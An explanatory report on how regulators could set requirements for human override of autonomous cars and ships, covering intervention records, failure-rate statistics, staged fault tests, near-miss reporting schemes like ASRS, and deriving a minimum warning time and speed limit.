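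NHTSA can read the full text of crash reports, but that text may be incomplete. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written reports to the agency. Outsiders who can compare a report with video or witness accounts may catch an omission that a busy regulator misses. Britain's Act deals with omissions partly by making it an offence to withhold certain safety information from the regulator. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future harm rather than to assign blame, which should make company staff more willing to talk about an intervention that went wrong.

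Secrecy also affects approval. The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving in April 2026 under an existing UN regulation for driver assistance, then sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. The new UN regulation on automated driving could worsen this problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, written case that the car is safe and reports from the road than on pass-fail tests. Anyone can look up what a published test requires, but outsiders can't check a confidential safety case to see how long the manufacturer assumed a driver or remote agent would take to respond, or whether it allowed for slow responses.

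## How failed interventions and trials could set requirements

Regulators can check an assumed response time only against records of real attempts to intervene, and crash reports supply few of these.

### What a record of an intervention should contain

A command can fail without the person who gave it knowing. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes how a controller told the helicopter 17 seconds before the collision to pass behind the airliner. As the controller spoke, someone on the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind", and the controller had no way to tell. A log kept in the tower would show a clear instruction, and only the helicopter's recorder shows that its crew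 never received it.

A useful record therefore covers both ends of the link:

| What to record | A case in which it mattered |
|---|---|
| Time of the alert | Uber's car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact in Tempe |
| Information shown to the person | The NTSB has not published what the agent in the Austin school bus case saw |
| Time of the command | *Manawanui*'s officer of the watch first ordered a turn 3 minutes 12 seconds before the grounding |
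| Receipt by the machine | The instruction to the helicopter never arrived in full |
| Mode | *Manawanui*'s autopilot was on |
| Physical response | *Manawanui*'s thrusters followed the ordered power but not the ordered direction |
| Last moment at which action could have helped | In Tempe, full braking had to begin about 1.1 seconds before impact |

The record also needs the software version and the driving or sailing conditions, so that analysts do not combine attempts that are not comparable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a log of this kind from a US trial of connected cars, which recorded vehicle data ten times a second alongside video. Analysts later labelled the video with the road layout, lighting and weather.

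Analysts have to calculate the last useful moment to intervene because no sensor records it, and the NTSB's figure for Tempe appears to be about a second too early. The calculation is harder when an intervention succeeds, because no one can observe what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to use data recorded before the intervention to estimate what would have happened otherwise, including how other road users might have moved. The record should therefore give a range for the last useful moment.

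### Counting successes as well as failures

Suppose a company reports three failed overrides in a year. That is alarming if its staff tried ten and much less so if they tried 3,000. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a common estimate of the failure probability after $n_f$ failures in $n$ attempts:

$$\hat p=\frac{n_f+1}{n+2}$$

This gives 33% for three failures in ten attempts and 0.13% for three in 3,000. The formula initially assumes that every failure probability is equally likely, so it is pessimistic when data are scarce. Eight attempts without a failure still give an estimate of 10%.

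Companies should count every occasion on which someone needed to intervene, whether or not anyone tried. If they counted only attempts, a company with inattentive staff could report fewer failures than one with alert staff, because an operator who has fallen asleep attempts nothing. They should count unnecessary interventions separately. Companies would not have to send a full record of every success, because totals for each set of conditions, full records of the failures and a random sample of the successes would be enough to calculate a rate and check it.

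### What 3,000 clean attempts can prove

Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a simple rule. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided that *n* is above 30. The limit is the failure rate *p* at which a clean run of *n* independent attempts would have only a 5% chance of happening:

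$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 interventions fail, a company needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 attempts, and two raise it to about 6,300.

The invented robotaxi company in the blackout example, whose 600 cars send ten requests a minute on a normal day, would collect 3,000 requests in five hours. Ships would need far longer. The captains in Wróbel and colleagues' survey had each answered about 11 emergency calls, so 3,000 calls would equal the experience of more than 270 captains. If the four ships in Japan's trials each needed one intervention a day, they would reach 3,000 after about two years. By then, IMO plans to be drafting its mandatory code.

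The rule also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failing and that one result does not affect the next. A software update can change that chance, so Salako and Muhammad apply their results only to the period between significant updates. Some earlier evidence can still be useful after a change, though counting all of it would be too generous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much to count when a car moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same in this example, so the figure does not account for the uncertainty an update would add.

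Trials run mostly in easy conditions can hide a high failure rate in difficult ones. If only 60 of the 3,000 successful attempts involved a poor link, the upper limit on the failure rate for poor links is 5%, which is 50 times the limit for all attempts together. A company should therefore state a separate limit for each condition that makes intervention harder.

Attempts that tend to fail together count as fewer independent attempts. Suppose the 3,000 attempts arrived in 100 batches of 30, as they might during power cuts, and each batch succeeded or failed as a whole. The company would then have only 100 independent results and an upper limit of 3%. Salako and Muhammad modelled a weaker link between consecutive results and found that very long runs without failure eventually lower the confidence a cautious assessor can have. A long spell of easy conditions could produce such a run even if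 the software were unreliable.

A log that records only "failure" also loses information. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that can wrongly intervene or wrongly fail to intervene. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then calculate the least favourable conclusion compatible with them. After a long run without failures, then one failure, one assessor who took account of the two kinds of error needed about 1,000 times as many further successes to regain confidence as assessors who combined them. Their example involves about a trillion decisions, far more than people will ever make from a control room, but the distinction matters for people too. Only a wrong "No" was dangerous in Austin, so a combined error rate for both answers would be a poor measure of the risk to children.

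### Staged tests and incident data

Companies can also provoke failures, which is faster than waiting for them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends deliberately introducing faults such as network loss, then checking whether the system detects the fault, contains it and falls back safely. Testers could cut the network link, send an operator several alerts at once, or display a misleading control mode. The control mode test should be run in a simulator or on a vessel with a safety crew, because a misled operator should not be the only person who can stop a real ship.

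| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Failures that nobody thought to test | How often they happen |
| Automatic logs from normal service | The failure rate in the conditions a fleet usually meets | Much about rare conditions |
| Cutting the link | Whether the machine notices and reaches a safe state in time | How often links fail in service |
| Sending several alerts at once | How much answers slow down and errors increase | How operators respond after months without an alert |
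| Showing a misleading mode | How long people take to discover the error | How often they make it in service |

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for autonomous cars, neither ordinary service nor deliberate testing always finds more faults. Suppose a machine ignores one command in ten when the link is poor, and the link is poor in one intervention in 1,000. A thousand ordinary interventions have about a 10% chance of exposing the fault, while 50 attempts over a deliberately weakened link have a more than 99% chance. If the fault instead appears in an everyday situation that the testers left out, ordinary service will expose it first.

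Staged tests can also reveal faults that hardly matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

To get a failure rate for a whole service, a regulator has to multiply the rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs. The staged tests supply the first number and the logs supply the second. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

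| Condition | Share of interventions | Failure rate in tests | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97% | 0.1% | 0.097% |
| Operator overloaded | 1.5% | 5% | 0.075% |
| Link lost | 1% | 20% | 0.200% |
| Mode display misleading | 0.5% | 50% | 0.250% |
| All | 100% | | 0.622% |

A misleading display is the rarest condition here but causes the most failures, so the company should fix it first.

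Simulator results need to be checked against real-world results. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They calculate an 83% probability that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points. This is below the 95% they required, so the simulator fails. People also behave differently when they know they are being tested, so a company should run some tests unannounced during normal shifts.

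### Confidential near-miss reports

People can report things that no sensor records, such as why they misread a screen. Aviation's best-known scheme for collecting such reports grew out of an accident on 1 December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

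The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, opened a reporting scheme in 1975 and received nothing in six months, as the pilots' association AOPA recounts. The airline pilots' union insisted that someone other than the regulator receive the reports. NASA took on the job, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

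1. A pilot, controller or other worker files a report, within ten days if they want protection from a penalty.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for details.
3. If the report reveals a hazard, ASRS alerts the organisation that can correct it, without naming the reporter.
4. ASRS returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, removes all identifying details and destroys the original.
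5. Selected reports go into a public database.

The FAA may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the reporter's first in five years.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than 2.3 million reports and sent out more than 8,150 alerts. It contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential tasks at critical stages of a flight. Many of the changes are small. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could overlook in bad weather. ASRS cannot order anyone to correct a hazard, and it accepts that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. Its report totals do not measure danger either, since reports have risen from about 400 a month in the early days to around 10,000 without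 a proportional rise in danger.

Britain started a similar aviation scheme, CHIRP, in 1982 and extended it to seafarers in 2003. IMO's safety management rules also require crews to report hazardous situations, but to their own company. In 1974, the warning also stayed within the crew's company.

Reports about autonomous ships and cars would be harder to anonymise than reports from airline pilots. Removing a pilot's name usually hides who wrote the report, because there are many thousands of pilots. But if a country has only two remote operations centres, colleagues could recognise the author at once. Whoever receives the reports would have to hold some back and publish their findings in groups.

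### Do near misses have the same causes as accidents?

Near-miss schemes are most useful if minor incidents and serious accidents have the same causes. In the 1930s, the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. Critics reply that many deaths happen without such warnings, and nobody can check the ratio because the original data are no longer available.

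*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested part of the theory with 13 years of records from more than 25,000 US mines. Mines with more nonfatal incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. With some ways of classifying injuries, but not others, the effect shrank steadily as the incidents became less severe.

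The study supports treating frequent minor incidents as a warning sign. It does not establish that minor and fatal incidents share causes, since a badly run mine could have many minor injuries and a high risk of death for different reasons. Earlier studies that examined causes directly had conflicting results.

The dispute is easier to settle case by case for failed interventions. The two crews in 1974 made the same mistake and differed mainly in how close they came to the mountain. Similarly, a ship on autopilot that doesn't respond to its crew's steering orders in open water has the same problem as *Manawanui*, but more room to recover. However, a car that scrapes a kerb while parking may have nothing in common with one that hits a pedestrian. Analysts should group near misses by the step that failed, such as a lost command or a wrong mode, and ask whether the same failure would have caused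 harm with less time or space.

### Hindsight and missing reports

People who know an attempt ended badly tend to think the right action was obvious, an error called hindsight bias. They may call the same 40-second response careless after a collision but normal after a near miss. For software, Salako and Muhammad assume that a rule written in advance determines the correct decision, independently of the software's own assessment. Reviewers of human interventions could also see each record only up to the moment of the command, with successes and failures mixed together. Before learning the outcome, they would decide what a competent operator should have done.

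Voluntary reports miss many close calls, as they did before the Washington collision. Homendy found that one reporting programme for pilots had received 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport in under five years, or about 18 a year. Radar-based data showed helicopters on two routes coming within 500 feet of an airplane 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. A looser measure, within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, gives 390 cases a month, though many were probably routine. Pilots and controllers also used other programmes, so the exact share that went unreported is unknown.

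The FAA already had evidence of repeated close encounters but did not analyse it properly or act in time, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). More data would therefore not have been enough, so a reporting rule should also give the regulator a deadline for a public response.

Companies have a stronger reason than pilots not to report failures, so cars and ships should send a report automatically whenever their movement doesn't match a command for more than a few seconds. Regulators should punish a missing report more severely than an honestly reported failure. Staff could report separately to an independent body, with protection like that ASRS gives pilots. A ten-day deadline for these reports would leave time to save the ship's data before the MASS Code's 30-day minimum for keeping it ends.

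Regulators can also use two separate sources to estimate how many failed interventions both missed. Suppose the automatic logs flag 40 failed interventions, staff report 30, and ten appear in both. Staff then reported a quarter of the cases in the logs. If they reported a quarter of all cases, the true total is 120, and the regulator knows about only 60 of them. The total would be higher if the most conspicuous failures tend to appear in both sources.

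### From takeover times to a minimum warning

The MASS Code asks that people be able to override software within a timeframe that minimises risk, as Leite Neves da Luz notes. With enough records of failed interventions and trials, a regulator could replace that phrase with a specific time limit.

Suppose half of all operators give a command within 60 seconds of an alert. The times follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, so the average is 72 seconds. The regulator will tolerate one failed intervention in 100.

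1. Set aside the failures that more time would not prevent. Operators give the wrong command in 0.5% of cases, and 0.1% of commands never reach the machine. The share left for late commands is

$$P_t=1-\frac{0.99}{0.995\times0.999}\approx0.004.$$

2. Find the time within which all but 0.4% of operators respond. For this distribution it is

$$60\times e^{2.65\times0.6}\approx294\ \text{seconds.}$$

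3. Add six seconds for the link and for the machine to accept the command. The minimum warning is 300 seconds, or five minutes.
4. Convert the time to a distance. At 12 knots, the ship covers 1,852 metres in five minutes. If it needs another 800 metres to turn clear, the alert must come at least 2,652 metres before the hazard.

If operators had only the average takeover time of 72 seconds, they would be late in 38% of cases. The minimum warning depends heavily on the slowest operators. If the spread were 0.8 instead of 0.6, with the same median, the minimum would rise from 294 seconds to more than eight minutes. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming directly that no more than 0.4% of takeovers are late would take about 750 takeovers, all within 294 seconds. The simulator study of remote vessel operators by Veitch and colleagues had 32 participants.

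A five-minute warning is enough only if the machine raises the alert. If it fails without one, the operator has to notice the failure first. Homendy cites a study of expert tower controllers whose average times for detecting abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. A delay of 204 seconds would take up more than two-thirds of those five minutes. Very early alerts are more likely to be false. An estimated 81 to 87% of air traffic controllers' conflict alerts are nuisance alerts, which may make controllers less responsive to real ones. The regulator should therefore also limit false alarms.

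The warning time also sets a speed limit. If the ship's sensors reliably detect hazards 1.5 nautical miles (2,778 metres) away, the highest speed that leaves five minutes is

$$\frac{2778-800}{300}\approx6.6\ \text{metres per second,}$$

or 12.8 knots. If a poor link doubles every takeover time, the limit falls to about 6.5 knots. The ship should slow down by itself as soon as it detects that the link has deteriorated.

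Some hazards will still appear too late to give the operator five minutes' warning. If a boat comes out from behind a headland 1,200 metres ahead, a ship at 12 knots has 65 seconds before it must turn, and about half of the operators would miss that deadline. In such cases, the ship should immediately alert the operator and start its own avoiding manoeuvre, while letting the operator change it. The ship should also act alone if an operator who received the full five minutes has not responded by the deadline.

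*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for this last line of defence to work independently of the general software and respond before the hazard becomes unrecoverable. Stopping is not safe everywhere, so the ship's approval documents should name a fallback for each part of the route.

The automatic manoeuvre needs a failure limit too. If 5% of hazards appear too late for the operator and the ship fails to avoid 10% of those, the overall failure rate is

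$$0.95\times1\%+0.05\times10\%=1.45\%,$$

which is above the regulator's limit. To stay within it, the ship must fail no more than 1% of the time when it acts alone. Showing this takes about 300 independent staged tests without a failure, with hazards that appear as late and in as much variety as they do at sea. A company that cannot pass them should keep the ship to routes and speeds that give the operator the full five minutes.
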